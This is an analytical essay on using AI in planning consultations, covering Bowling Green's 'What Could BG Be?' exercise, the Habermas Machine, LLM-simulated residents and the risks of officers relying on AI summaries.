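The largest American test in planning took place in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green. About 150,000 people live in the county, and the local chamber of commerce expects 233,000 by 2050. In 2023 the county began work on a long-term vision called BG 2050, and about 100 local leaders joined. From 14 February to 17 March 2025 it also asked everyone else what they would like to see over the next 25 years, through an online exercise on Polis called "What Could BG Be?" Jigsaw, a Google unit, then analysed the results with Sensemaker, a tool built on Google's Gemini model, according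 to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* reports that 7,890 people took part and contributed 3,940 distinct ideas. According to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*, they cast 1,034,868 votes, and the published report groups the ideas under 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's meetings.

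Sam Ford, whose firm InnoEngine ran the exercise for Warren County, Kentucky, told StateScoop that with public discussions, "the more successful you are, the harder it becomes to do something with it". Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* puts the time saved at 28 days of work. This is a vendor's estimate, but sorting nearly 4,000 ideas by hand would certainly have taken a long time. Mistakes by the model would have done limited harm, because counting votes doesn't require a model and misfiling an idea doesn't change how many people supported it.

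People had already decided which statements to keep before Sensemaker processed them. Ten days before the consultation ended, residents had submitted about 5,500 statements, and nearly 3,500 remained after moderation, which mainly removed duplicates (Horowitz (2025), in *BG 2050*). Some of this is unavoidable, because residents don't want to vote on the same proposal many times. But if a moderator treats "more disabled parking downtown" as a duplicate of "more parking downtown", residents can't vote on disabled parking specifically.

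### How representative it was

The participants made up about 5% of the county's population, a far larger share than any public meeting there attracts. Several accounts describe them as one in ten residents of Bowling Green, but that figure is based on the city's population alone, while the participants came from the whole county.

The number of participants doesn't show whether they resembled the other 95% of residents. Volunteers looked for participants at soup kitchens, flea markets, rural diners and international grocery shops, and the organisers took library iPads to places with less internet access. They reached Burmese refugees and Bosnian-American families, among others. County News describes these efforts but doesn't break down the participants by age, income or home ownership, and all responses were anonymous. The outreach made a fair mix of participants more likely but didn't guarantee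 one.

*How a Kentucky community is using AI*, an August 2025 PBS report by Woodruff and Carlson, includes four participants' own accounts. Laura Torres, who had recently moved into a home built by the charity Habitat for Humanity, liked being able to answer before work or during a break. Dore Hunt, a dairy farmer, had given up on planning meetings because she felt the houses would be built whatever she said, but the exercise got her involved again. Under the formula for who attends meetings, the exercise made taking part easier for Torres and convinced Hunt that it might be worth the effort.

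Hunt and two of the others are also on the county's list of volunteers who worked on the BG 2050 vision, though, so they aren't typical of the people who clicked on a link. Google Cloud's figure that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan also needs caution, because the company doesn't say how many people answered or how the surveyors found them.

Organisers can choose the participants instead. For *Polis 2.0*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill recruited just over 1,000 Americans to discuss AI, with quotas for gender, race, region, income and other traits. They could report that their sample had slightly too many Democrats and too few people under 25. Warren County's votes were anonymous, so it can't report how its participants differed from the population. "We the People", a national project inspired by Bowling Green, also chose its participants to match the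 population, drawing about 2,500 people from every congressional district (PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*). A county could do both by inviting anyone to submit ideas and choosing a sample of residents to vote on them.

### What 80% agreement means

The best-known result is that people mostly agreed. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that Sensemaker found 2,370 ideas, or 60% of the total, that at least 80% of respondents supported. The average participant voted on 131 ideas, about 3% of the total, so the average idea received about 263 votes. For such an idea, 80% support means roughly 210 people, whereas 80% of all participants would be more than 6,000. That is enough to show that an idea is popular among participants, provided the people who voted on it were typical of the rest. By comparison, in the largest Polis discussion its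 makers list, in Germany, 33,000 people cast nearly two million votes on 1,000 statements, or about 2,000 votes per statement.

A more serious difficulty is that residents didn't have to choose between ideas. Someone could agree with all 2,370 popular ideas, although the county can't afford them all, and the votes wouldn't show which she would give up first or how much she cares about each. A night bus with 80% support may matter more than a farmers' market with 85%, particularly to someone whose shift ends at two in the morning.

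Residents agreed less when ideas involved trade-offs. InnoEngine and the county's planners later sorted the votes by the chapters of an official plan and published the result as *Community Preferences Analysis* (2026). Residents strongly supported cycle lanes and trails, but less so when projects required large tax increases or took much space from cars. They broadly wanted more affordable housing but were divided on rent regulation, mandates and tax-funded solutions. They wanted to protect farmland and have more kinds of housing, preferably on vacant plots in built-up areas, but disagreed about high-rise towers.

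The exercise revealed agreement about aims, but not what people would accept to achieve them, which is usually what a planning dispute is about. This was because the organisers had asked an open question about 2050, not because the software had failed.

### From the votes to a plan

Discussion did take place in Bowling Green, but mostly among other people. Eight volunteer groups had been meeting monthly on subjects such as housing, infrastructure and tourism. During 2025 they considered the public results alongside their own ideas and wrote recommendations. The *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the county's governing body received on 30 April, combines these into nine priorities, including land use and infrastructure, lifelong learning, and wellness. Most of the volunteers it lists represent employers, public bodies or charities, and only a few are listed simply as residents.

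The plan doesn't show which recommendations came from the public votes and which from the groups. It includes shuttles for shift workers, for example, but a resident who voted for better buses can't tell whether the votes led to them. The votes' influence is easier to see on the riverfront, which the county was already planning to redevelop. After more than 80% of the votes were positive, the county continued with the project and began exploring an amphitheatre for outdoor music. The votes seem to have strengthened the existing project and added to it.

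The strategic plan sets out a vision, but the rules on what anyone may build belong in the county's comprehensive plan. A new comprehensive plan is expected by the end of 2027, according to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter*. The commission scheduled face-to-face meetings and online surveys from August to December 2026 on draft goals and what people want in particular areas. The meetings matter more for deliberation than the million votes because residents there can ask which fields the county intends to keep. The county presents its own analysis of the votes as a starting point that doesn't replace deliberation.

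Taiwan used Polis when the public was divided over ride-sharing rules. Proposals that won support across groups in the voting then went to discussions among the people affected, and after that to the slower work of writing regulations. Tang treats the voting as a way to listen before the hard bargaining begins.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis picks out statements that people have already written. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works with small groups, typically of about five people:

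1. Each person privately writes a few sentences on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the answers and drafts several statements that might express the group's view.
3. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A program treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and selects the winner.
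5. The participants read the result and write criticisms of it.
6. The model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, the program holds another simulated election, and the participants judge the revised statement.

In step 4, the system chooses a draft by election, not simply by which one reads best. If four shopkeepers and one disabled resident discussed the shopping street, the shopkeepers' predicted votes could still outvote her and select a draft about customer parking that suits them perfectly. She therefore relies heavily on step 5, in which she can write that the draft ignores the only space she can use.

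More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In one of them, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for clarity and fairness. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points by the end of the process. The revised statements incorporated criticism from the minority while keeping to the majority's position. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

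The 56% is only slightly above an even split. The human mediators were also ordinary participants given the job, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional. But few planning authorities can afford a professional mediator for every five residents, so a tool that does as well as an amateur could still be useful.

The questions in the Habermas Machine study concerned national policy, such as immigration, childcare and the minimum wage. Most participants had opinions on these but no particular stake in the group's answer, which nobody was going to carry out. A neighbour who would lose a parking space may be much less willing to change position. A local scheme also depends on facts about the site, which the Habermas Machine doesn't check. If all five people in a group wrongly believed that a fire engine could get past a proposed row of trees, the system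 would still help them agree to plant the trees.

Scale is another problem. A thousand residents in groups of five would produce 200 statements. Someone would have to combine these, and would face all the difficulties of writing any other summary.

More recent papers give reasons for caution about the approach itself. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that "discovers" consensus among positions people have written from AI that "generates" consensus statements, and think the second kind risks replacing deliberation. They cite the Habermas Machine as an example of AI that identifies agreement, but by their own distinction it seems to generate it. They also warn that AI could produce agreement without the learning that makes agreement valuable. That objection applies to the Habermas Machine because its participants respond to a draft and never talk to one another, so the disabled resident's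 criticism may change the text without any of the four shopkeepers hearing why.

Hafid and colleagues note that having a model rewrite opinions brings biases of its own, including the weaker representation of minority views that appeared in the DeliberationBank tests. But Polis can only select existing comments, while a model might propose a compromise that nobody in the group has written, such as "plant the trees, but keep two wide bays by the chemist". Such a proposal would help the group, as long as everyone could see that it came from the model and the people who need the bays could say whether they would work.

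### Help while people are talking

Some tools work during an ordinary conversation. With Dembrane, the Dutch system that lets participants challenge its analysis on the spot, people scan a code, put a phone on the table and talk in small groups. The program transcribes what they say and looks for themes across the groups. Consultation Guru reports that its makers claim almost 3,000 projects in two years, with about 20,000 conversations and 6,000 recorded hours, and work with cities including Amsterdam and Vienna. These figures show that people use the program but don't measure how accurately it interprets what they say.

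If a disabled resident corrects the analysis aloud, the shopkeepers hear why she needs the space, so her correction also contributes to the deliberation. But she must be in the room and willing to contradict the analysis in front of her neighbours. A facilitator could help by asking each table to name one thing the analysis has missed, which is easier to answer than "Who disagrees?"

Other programs take over part of the facilitator's job. A Stanford platform uses timed agendas and automatic turn-taking so that confident speakers can't take up the whole session. Participants rated its automated moderator about as highly as a human one. Managing time and turns requires little understanding of what people say, but a moderator that asks questions or rewrites rude remarks needs much more, and has more power over the discussion.

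*D-Agree* (2020), by Takayuki Ito and colleagues, describes an early automated facilitator for online discussions, a Japanese system also called D-Agree. The system sorts posts into issues, ideas, and arguments for and against, a scheme that the planning theorist Horst Rittel helped to devise in about 1970. It then posts prompts to develop the discussion, such as asking for the drawbacks of an idea that has drawn only praise. The researchers ran a public trial with Nagoya's city government. The system predates today's language models, which would probably classify posts better and ask less mechanical questions. The trial is therefore better evidence that a city will host such a discussion than of what AI can now do.

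Asking for drawbacks is a good habit for any moderator, because participants may not notice when a moderator is biased. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people regarded a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally one-sided. High ratings from participants therefore can't show that an AI moderator treated everyone fairly. An authority could check this by comparing how often the moderator interrupted or prompted people on each side, or reworded what they said.

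### The case for AI facilitation at scale

Enríquez and colleagues start from the premise that democracies must currently choose "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members and needs trained facilitators, a venue and payments for members. Anyone can contribute to an open comment period, but people don't respond to each other.

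They argue that AI could ease this choice by supporting parts of deliberation with few extra resources for each additional person. A model can prompt people to reflect on their first reaction, combine thousands of contributions, and keep discussions civil and balanced. Their conditions are that the AI should leave people free to make up their own minds, encourage respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and support citizens' work without doing it for them. Under the last condition, a model may help a resident put her argument into words, but it shouldn't decide where parking goes.

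Proponents of using language models in deliberation cite experiments on separate parts of the process. When a model suggested politer wording during political arguments, the conversations improved and people's views on policy stayed the same. On a German participation platform, recommending other people's comments to users increased participation. In a study by Enríquez, an AI that asked people to explain their own position, without offering new information, made extreme views less common. People's arguments didn't get any better, which suggests that they moderated because they thought more about other perspectives.

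Enríquez and colleagues write that the parts can work in well-designed settings, but they don't claim that the parts already do so reliably, and they still regard face-to-face discussion as the best kind. They also accept that deliberation is slow by nature, and think AI should make information easier to find without hurrying the thinking. This may not suit a planning authority that buys a tool to save time.

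The economic part of the argument is convincing for translation, sorting and turn-taking. It is weaker for the exchange of reasons, because cheaper software doesn't let a resident listen to more than perhaps a dozen neighbours in an evening. With thousands of participants, most will encounter each other's arguments only in small groups or through a summary, so the quality of the summary matters as much as it does in a written consultation.

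### Who loses from a scheme everyone likes

Hafid and colleagues warn that choosing opinions for broad agreement, as consensus-seeking tools do, may hide conflicting preferences and exclude minority views. This can be serious in planning because most schemes leave somebody worse off, and statements that everyone can accept often don't mention who that will be.

For example, the plan for Bowling Green proposes exploring where denser housing could go "while maintaining existing neighborhood character and identity". Hardly anyone could object to that. But if 83,000 more people are to live in the county, some new homes will replace fields and others will be built next to people who didn't want them. If the county builds too few, newcomers and renters will pay higher rents. Hunt, the farmer, already struggles to find land for more cows. She, a homeowner near a vacant plot and a family looking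 for a flat could all agree with the plan's wording, but they can't all get what they want.

Anonymous voting adds to the difficulty because the county government can't tell whether the 15% who oppose a new road are scattered across the county or all live beside it. Doug Gorman, who heads that government, still values anonymity because he had to judge ideas without knowing who had proposed them or which party the proposers belonged to, an advantage in a divided country.

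Enríquez and colleagues would reply that good deliberation changes disagreement rather than suppressing it. They want models to support constructive disagreement, resist "premature consensus" and represent minority views faithfully. Software can be built to show conflict. The county's analysis of its votes uses an index to separate ideas that most groups like, ideas that most groups dislike and ideas that divide the groups, and it openly lists divisive subjects such as nuclear energy and rent regulation.

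There is also a practical case for beginning with agreement, since people who have found that they agree about the riverfront may argue more calmly about flats. According to the Financial Times' *How bots could help revive democracy*, Gorman is taking the shared priorities first and leaving the more divisive ideas for later. This seems reasonable as long as residents debate flats before the county settles its land-use policy. If the popular projects use up the money and land first, the divisive ideas will have been rejected by default.

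The reply works better for disagreement between large groups than for a loss that falls on a few people. An index based on voting groups will detect that two camps differ over towers, but it would miss the 60 disabled residents if they were spread across both camps, as in the parking vote example. Consultation Guru similarly considers these tools well suited to setting a direction and exploring options, but doubts their use for hard choices, where people with very specific interests need to be involved directly.

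An authority can address this without new software. Officers could note beside each popular statement who would be worse off and whether those people had agreed to it. For the shopping street, the entry might read, "94% agree with removing all the parking, but the 60 people who could no longer use the street do not." In its next survey, Warren County could ask whether new homes should go on a specific field or a specific vacant plot in town, then invite the farmer and the neighbours to the same meeting.

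## Simulated residents in place of real ones

To hold that meeting, the county would have to find the farmer and the neighbours and agree on an evening. A language model could simulate all of them in a few seconds. A simulated resident is a language model prompted to answer as a person with given characteristics, such as age, income and home. A planner can simulate a thousand different residents with one model by changing the description.

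A council could use simulated residents to rehearse a consultation, predict its result or replace it. To rehearse it, the council would test the plan for the hypothetical shopping street on simulated residents, look for objections it had missed, and then consult real residents. To predict the result, it would estimate the outcome, say 60% in favour, and compare the estimate with the actual replies. To replace the consultation, it would decide from the simulated answers alone. Mistakes matter least in a rehearsal, because an officer can check each objection and residents still have their say. If the council replaces the consultation, it may never find out that the model was wrong.

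Several firms sell "synthetic audiences" that are meant to show how the public will react to a proposal. Hausladen and colleagues accept that a simulated audience might warn a council that people will ask about the cost. But it couldn't have shown that 36% of their participants would ask, and a council needs that figure to judge how much leaving out the cost matters.

### Two simulated districts of Beijing

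The idea reached planning in 2024, through two systems built at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhou, Lin, Jin and Li (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, believed theirs was the first to simulate public participation in planning with language models. It consists of agents, which are language models with a role and a task, and works like this:

1. A planner agent receives a map with 42 empty plots and gives each plot one of eight uses, such as school, clinic, office or park.
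2. A program creates 1,000 residents. It draws their age, gender, education and family size from census figures and assigns each a home. It also adds some residents in particular circumstances, such as old people living alone and families with a sick member.
3. Each resident agent lists the three to five land uses it needs most.
4. The residents of each neighbourhood discuss the plan. In each of three rounds, 50 of them comment on the land near their homes, while the rest "listen", meaning that they receive a summary. Planners call this a fishbowl discussion when people do it.
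5. The planner agent revises the plan for that neighbourhood and moves on to the next.

The researchers tried the program on two real districts: Huilongguan, a crowded commuter district of about 85,000 people, and Dahongmen, an older and more haphazard district of about 73,000. The program treated nearly everything in them except housing and major green spaces as empty land.

In *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning*, Zhou, Lin and Li (2024) added a chief planner and four assistant planners to run the discussions. They compared the resulting plans with plans by eight professional planners and several programs, using four measures. Service is the share of basic services, such as schools and shops, within 500 metres of a resident's home. Ecology is the share of residents who live within 300 metres of a park or open space. Satisfaction is the share of the land uses on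 a resident's own list that lie within 500 metres, so a resident who listed four and has three nearby scores 0.75. Inclusion is the same figure for vulnerable groups only. All four are averages over the simulated residents.

| Huilongguan | Service | Ecology | Satisfaction | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random plan | 0.491 | 0.505 | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Professional planners | 0.713 | 0.586 | 0.692 | 0.714 |
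| Program trained to maximise service and ecology | 0.773 | 0.747 | 0.708 | 0.716 |
| Agents, before discussion | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Agents, after discussion | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

The agents' final plan scored highest on satisfaction and inclusion, and did so in Dahongmen too. The discussion raised both scores but led to some loss of green space.

But no real resident of Huilongguan had seen the plan. The satisfaction score measures how well the plan matched lists of wishes that the model wrote when told to be, for example, an office worker or a widow living alone. Before the plan was scored, the same agents commented on it and the planner agent revised it to suit them. The professionals started from the same map, but the paper doesn't mention showing them the agents' wishes. If they didn't see them, their plans were scored against wishes that only the planner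 agent had been able to plan for.

A random plan scored higher on satisfaction than the professionals did in Huilongguan, which suggests that the measure mostly rewards scattering facilities. It also uses straight-line distance, so a clinic on the far side of a railway counts as near. When Zhou, Lin, Jin and Li replaced the agents' individual profiles with the same description ("a resident living in a region in the city") for the discussion, satisfaction and inclusion fell by only 5% to 8%, so most of the score didn't depend on the profiles.

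Zhou, Lin and Li write that their framework goes beyond what Arnstein called tokenism, because the agents' comments change the plan. But no citizen took part, so none gained any power. The researchers say that they don't aim to replace real people, and that they left out land ownership and building costs. The system makes more sense as a quick way to produce a draft that residents could then criticize.

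### The case for trying plans on a simulated city

*Urban planning in the era of large language models* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of the Tsinghua researchers, makes the fullest case for such tools. It argues that planners usually evaluate a plan after it has been built, when it is too late to improve it much, and rely on expert opinion and interviews before then. Simulated residents could try out a district before it is built. Each agent would have an age, a job and a memory of where it had been, and could look up routes with a navigation tool. Planners could then estimate how far people would travel and which facilities they would use.

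The researchers checked the agents' simulated visits to facilities in two communities, one in New York and one in Chicago, against data on real movements. The agents' most visited places closely matched the real hotspots, and the estimates of which services people use within a 15-minute walk or cycle ride also closely matched the data.

This supports simulation, and the test was fairer than the one in Beijing because the answers came from outside the model. But it concerns where people go, which depends a good deal on where things are, and that is a different question from whether they would accept losing a parking space to get a tree. Zheng and colleagues themselves warn that behaviour is hard to predict over several years, and that language models know less about small cities and poorer places.

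*Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* (2026) describes a more recent system that bases simulated opinions more closely on simulated behaviour. A program simulates a week of residents' trips, and a model then answers interview questions as one of those residents. The model is given that resident's failed trips, long journeys and everyday errands, and is instructed to use nothing else. If its answers include a complaint about getting to the clinic, a planner can look up the trip behind the complaint and, although the trip is invented, walk the route in person.

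### Predicting how people respond to a message

The best evidence that language models can predict people's responses comes from social science. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with nearly 120,000 American participants. In such experiments, researchers show people different messages, chosen at random, and measure how much each message changes their answers. The study used GPT-4 to simulate the participants and compared 469 predicted effects with the effects measured in the experiments.

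The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. They stayed accurate for studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results from its training data. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, using a slightly different set of effects.

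A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be very inaccurate. Suppose three leaflets about the shopping street raise support by one, two and three points, and a model predicts two, four and six. The correlation is 1, but every prediction is double the real effect. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology writes that GPT-4 similarly overestimated effects by about a factor of two. A council could reasonably use it to pick the clearest leaflet, but not to forecast how many objections the leaflet would prevent. Bickley adds that averaging the model's forecasts with those made by people was more accurate than using either alone.

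Findings differ on which groups the models get wrong. In these experiments, Bickley reports, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Pew Research Center, which runs large American opinion polls, finds that AI estimates are less accurate for Republican views than for Democratic ones. Both may be right, since the experiments measured how far a message moves people and Pew looked at the views they already held. A council therefore can't take a bias found in one study and correct for it in its own.

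### Tests on housing and neighbourhood questions

A test published in November 2026 comes closer to what a council would ask. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used a yearly survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who had answered in 2025 by giving GPT-4.1 the person's background and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions new to the 2026 survey, on housing, transport, neighbourhoods and trust. The researchers registered its predictions before any of the 1,161 real residents answered those questions.

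The model predicted well how the questions would rank by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for simple statistical forecasts. It was even better at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents, and was nearly as accurate as using one half of the real respondents to predict the other half. Its average answers were typically off by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

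The individual answers were much worse:

| | Simulated residents | Real residents |
|---|---|---|
| Walk "a few times a week" | 85% | 16% |
| Chose "stay in your current home" | 75% | 30% |
| Had opened a window in the past day | 64% | 37.5% |
| Know nothing about the Homeland neighbourhood | 4% | 56% |

On 20 of the 22 questions, the distribution of simulated answers differed clearly from the real one, usually because the model gave nearly all the simulated residents the same one or two answers. When asked how often they cycled, all the simulated Baltimore residents answered "never". The errors were largest on questions about a person's own street, the local housing market and plans to move, which are the topics planners most often ask residents about.

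The simulated residents also showed too much knowledge. More than half of the real residents knew nothing about Homeland, but the model was trained on text about it and had trouble simulating people who knew nothing. This could matter in a rehearsal, because if the simulated residents of the shopping street all respond as though they understand "active frontage", the council won't discover that real residents can't understand its leaflet.

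For 44 questions asked in both years, ranking the average real answers from 2025 gave almost the same order as in 2026 (a correlation of 0.98). A council that has asked a question before would probably do better to look up the old replies than to simulate new ones.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a classic planning dispute. In an earlier survey, 843 Americans had rated their support for affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home, on a scale from 1 to 4. Support was 0.47 points lower on average at the closer distance, and the drop was 0.29 points larger among owners than among renters. Eight language models answered the same questions while posing as Democrats, Republicans and independents who owned or rented their homes.

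Seven of the eight failed to reproduce the gap between owners and renters closely enough. One of those, Mistral 7B, even became keener on the housing as it approached. The eighth, Qwen 2.5 14B, looked like a success until the researchers split the gap by party:

| How much more owners' support fell than renters' | Real people | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Republicans | 0.34 | 0.04 |
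| Independents | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average of the three | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Qwen's average was nearly right because its two errors, one in each direction, largely cancelled out. Its responses barely reflected the difference between Republican owners and renters. Although it passed the overall test, it would have badly misled a council using it in a mostly Republican suburb.

Within a typical group, such as Democratic renters, Qwen's answers varied about a tenth as much as real people's. Three other models each gave answers that did not vary at all within at least half of the groups. Qwen's result also depended on the order of the questions. The gap between owners and renters was about 0.06 when the question about the nearby project came first and about 0.43 when it came second, while people's answers showed no clear shift. Asking three of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing changed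 between a fifth and a third of their choices. Anyone with an interest in the outcome could therefore try several versions of the prompt and publish the result that suited them.

All eight models were small and are now old, so Cai and colleagues' results are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do on the same questions. The lack of variety is harder to dismiss, since GPT-4.1's answers in Baltimore also varied too little, even with far more information about each person. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models on policy opinions and found them weak on subgroups and very sensitive to the wording of the instructions. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* included a new question on housing zoning. The simulation got approval of President Trump right to within about four points, but it missed by up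 to 30 points in some small groups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had a commercial interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the other studies.

Training can narrow the gap between simulated and real answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million real answers from past studies, and its answers to new studies came much closer to the spread of real answers. In Baltimore, similar training improved a model's predictions of which questions would divide opinion most, though its answers still varied too little. I expect further progress, so an argument against replacing residents that depends on the models being inaccurate may not last.

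### The argument for asking nobody

Written out, the argument for replacing a consultation has three premises:

1. A language model can predict residents' average opinion.
2. The average opinion is what planners need.
3. Being asked has no value of its own.

If all three are true, a council that has run the simulation gains nothing from also asking residents, so it should not ask them.

The claim about averages is partly true already. In Baltimore, the predicted average was within 0.10 of the real one on 14 of the 22 questions, which would be good enough for many purposes. It was further off on the other eight, and nothing in the model's output showed which ones they were, so a council has to ask some real people to find out. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, by van Loon and Kanopka, therefore studies ways to use predictions alongside human answers instead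 of in their place. A small survey of residents plus a simulation might then be as informative as a larger survey, which would save money.

Even a perfect average would be a poor guide to the shopping street, because planners couldn't learn about the 60 disabled residents from "60% in favour". Planners need the average for some decisions, such as whether people would rather have a playground or a bowling green. But when a scheme could seriously harm someone, they need to know who would be harmed and why, and whether the harm can be avoided.

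A council could also get some of residents' reasons from simulated residents. A model told to answer as a wheelchair user, for example, would very likely bring up parking. But someone has to think of including a wheelchair user. Zhou, Lin, Jin and Li included ten families with a sick member among their 1,000 agents because they had decided that such families mattered. If a council doesn't think of night workers, its simulation won't include any, whereas a real night worker can write in even if nobody thought of her.

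The model's output also wouldn't reflect that the only other space on this street is on a slope. It could include the point that slopes are a problem for wheelchairs, and an officer could then go and look. Rehearsal is useful for raising points like this, and it could help most with people who seldom take part in consultations. The officer should treat the output as a list of things to check, since it is no evidence that any real resident is worried about the slope.

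### If the model got all 1,000 submissions right

A defender of replacement could promise to predict individual submissions instead of averages. Suppose a model predicts all 1,000 submissions about the shopping street, word for word, before the consultation opens, and the council somehow knows that the predictions are right. They include the 60 letters about disabled parking, in which each writer explains how far they can walk. Officers read everything with care, and then the council cancels the consultation. This might be unlawful in England if the council has a duty to consult, but would the residents have lost anything that matters?

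The officers have lost no information. They can check a predicted letter by measuring the street, just as they would a real one. Anyone who thinks consultation is only a way of collecting facts and opinions should welcome the cancellation, since it saved 1,000 people an evening each.

Even if a model correctly predicts the letters residents would have written, skipping the consultation deprives them of the chance to form those views by reading the plan and perhaps arguing about it with a neighbour. Some would have learned, for example, that their neighbour can't walk 40 metres. The council could partly address this by publishing the plan anyway, but then it would be odd not to let people reply.

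After making a submission, a resident can also withdraw it, show it to her councillor or complain that nobody answered it. If it concerns an English local plan, it gives her the right to speak to the inspector. A model's prediction of her submission gives her none of these options. The council holds the prediction, and she may not know that it exists.

How the council has treated her also matters. An employer about to make a worker redundant might know exactly what she would say at their meeting. If he considered all of it fairly, decided against her, and sent the notice without holding the meeting, most people would think he had wronged her, although the meeting would have changed nothing. I think the same applies fairly well to planning, because a council may also hear an objection and go ahead regardless. It owes the people it is about to harm a chance to speak to it, even if it can guess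 what they'll say.

Pollsters have reached a similar view about their own work, where much less is at stake for the person answering. Pew Research Center accepts that AI may become better at imitating people's answers, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people. "Polling is fundamentally about humans," its vice president for methods, Courtney Kennedy, said in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). The Conversation's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* argues that decision makers use surveys to listen to the people they affect, and that simulated respondents weaken this connection. Both organisations could be right even though they have an interest in people continuing to answer surveys or take part in research.

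There are two decent replies. The first is that being asked matters little to someone who will never answer. An accurate simulation might serve a night worker who sleeps through every drop-in event better than an invitation would. That seems right to me, but it is a reason to simulate her as well as invite her. The second is that people don't want to be asked about everything. Hardly anyone would feel wronged if a model chose the colour of the benches. So the value of being asked probably depends on what a person stands to lose, and may be close to nothing for a minor choice.

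Replacing consultation with simulation can matter to residents even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose a council is deciding whether to replace parking spaces with trees, and it reads predicted letters from 60 residents who want to keep the parking. If the letters persuade the council, the residents get what they needed and may never hear how the decision was made, so it is hard to see much harm. But suppose the council reads the letters just as carefully, decides that the trees matter more, and removes the spaces. One of the 60 drives to the chemist, finds a flower bed where she used to park, and rings the council to ask why nobody consulted her. The officer can truthfully tell her that the council already knew what she would say, even though it never asked her.

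## Officers' reliance on summaries and the duty to consider

Suppose the council had consulted on the parking, and the woman had written in but the council had decided against her. She might still ring, this time to ask whether anyone had read her letter. If the council used a summarising tool, the officer could truthfully reply that the tool had summarised the letter, that a manager had approved the tool, and that there had been a human in the loop throughout, even if nobody had read her letter.

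### What the human in the loop does

Green and colleagues write that they designed PlanAI to keep a "human in the loop". The phrase can describe very different amounts of work. A manager may approve the method after judging that the tool did well enough in tests. Officers may check a sample of its summaries against the submissions. Or they may read every submission and use the summaries only as an aid.

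| What people do | Submissions they read, out of 1,000 | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the method | None, or a few examples | How the tool did on earlier submissions |
| Check a sample of 50 | 50 | Roughly how often its summaries are wrong |
| Read everything | 1,000 | What each person wrote |

Approving the method protects residents only if the tool was tested on responses similar to those it will summarise. A tool that did well on short comments about a cycleway may do worse on long letters about a hospital, and the test results become less relevant each time the supplier changes the model.

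Checking a sample of summaries helps estimate how often the tool makes errors in this consultation, but it leaves most of those errors uncorrected. If an officer checks 50 of the 1,000 summaries and finds three bad ones, about 60 of the 1,000 are probably bad, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 165. She can correct the three but doesn't know where the others are, and the letter about the fire engine had only a one in 20 chance of being in her sample. The council should decide beforehand what it will do if the sample turns out badly, because by the time it has the results, the deadline will be close and carrying on will be tempting.

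Of the three options, only reading everything would let the officer answer yes to the woman on the phone. But reading everything can mean reading each letter attentively, or reading the summary first and skimming the letter to confirm it.

### How well people check

The second habit is a form of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The report notes that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. According to the literature summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. An officer makes the first mistake if she accepts that a resident supports the scheme when the letter opposes it, and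 the second if she never thinks about fire engines because the summary doesn't mention them.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check figures attributed to AI. They showed 2,784 Americans ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that the researchers had prepared but presented as AI output. Some of the figures were deliberately wrong. Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

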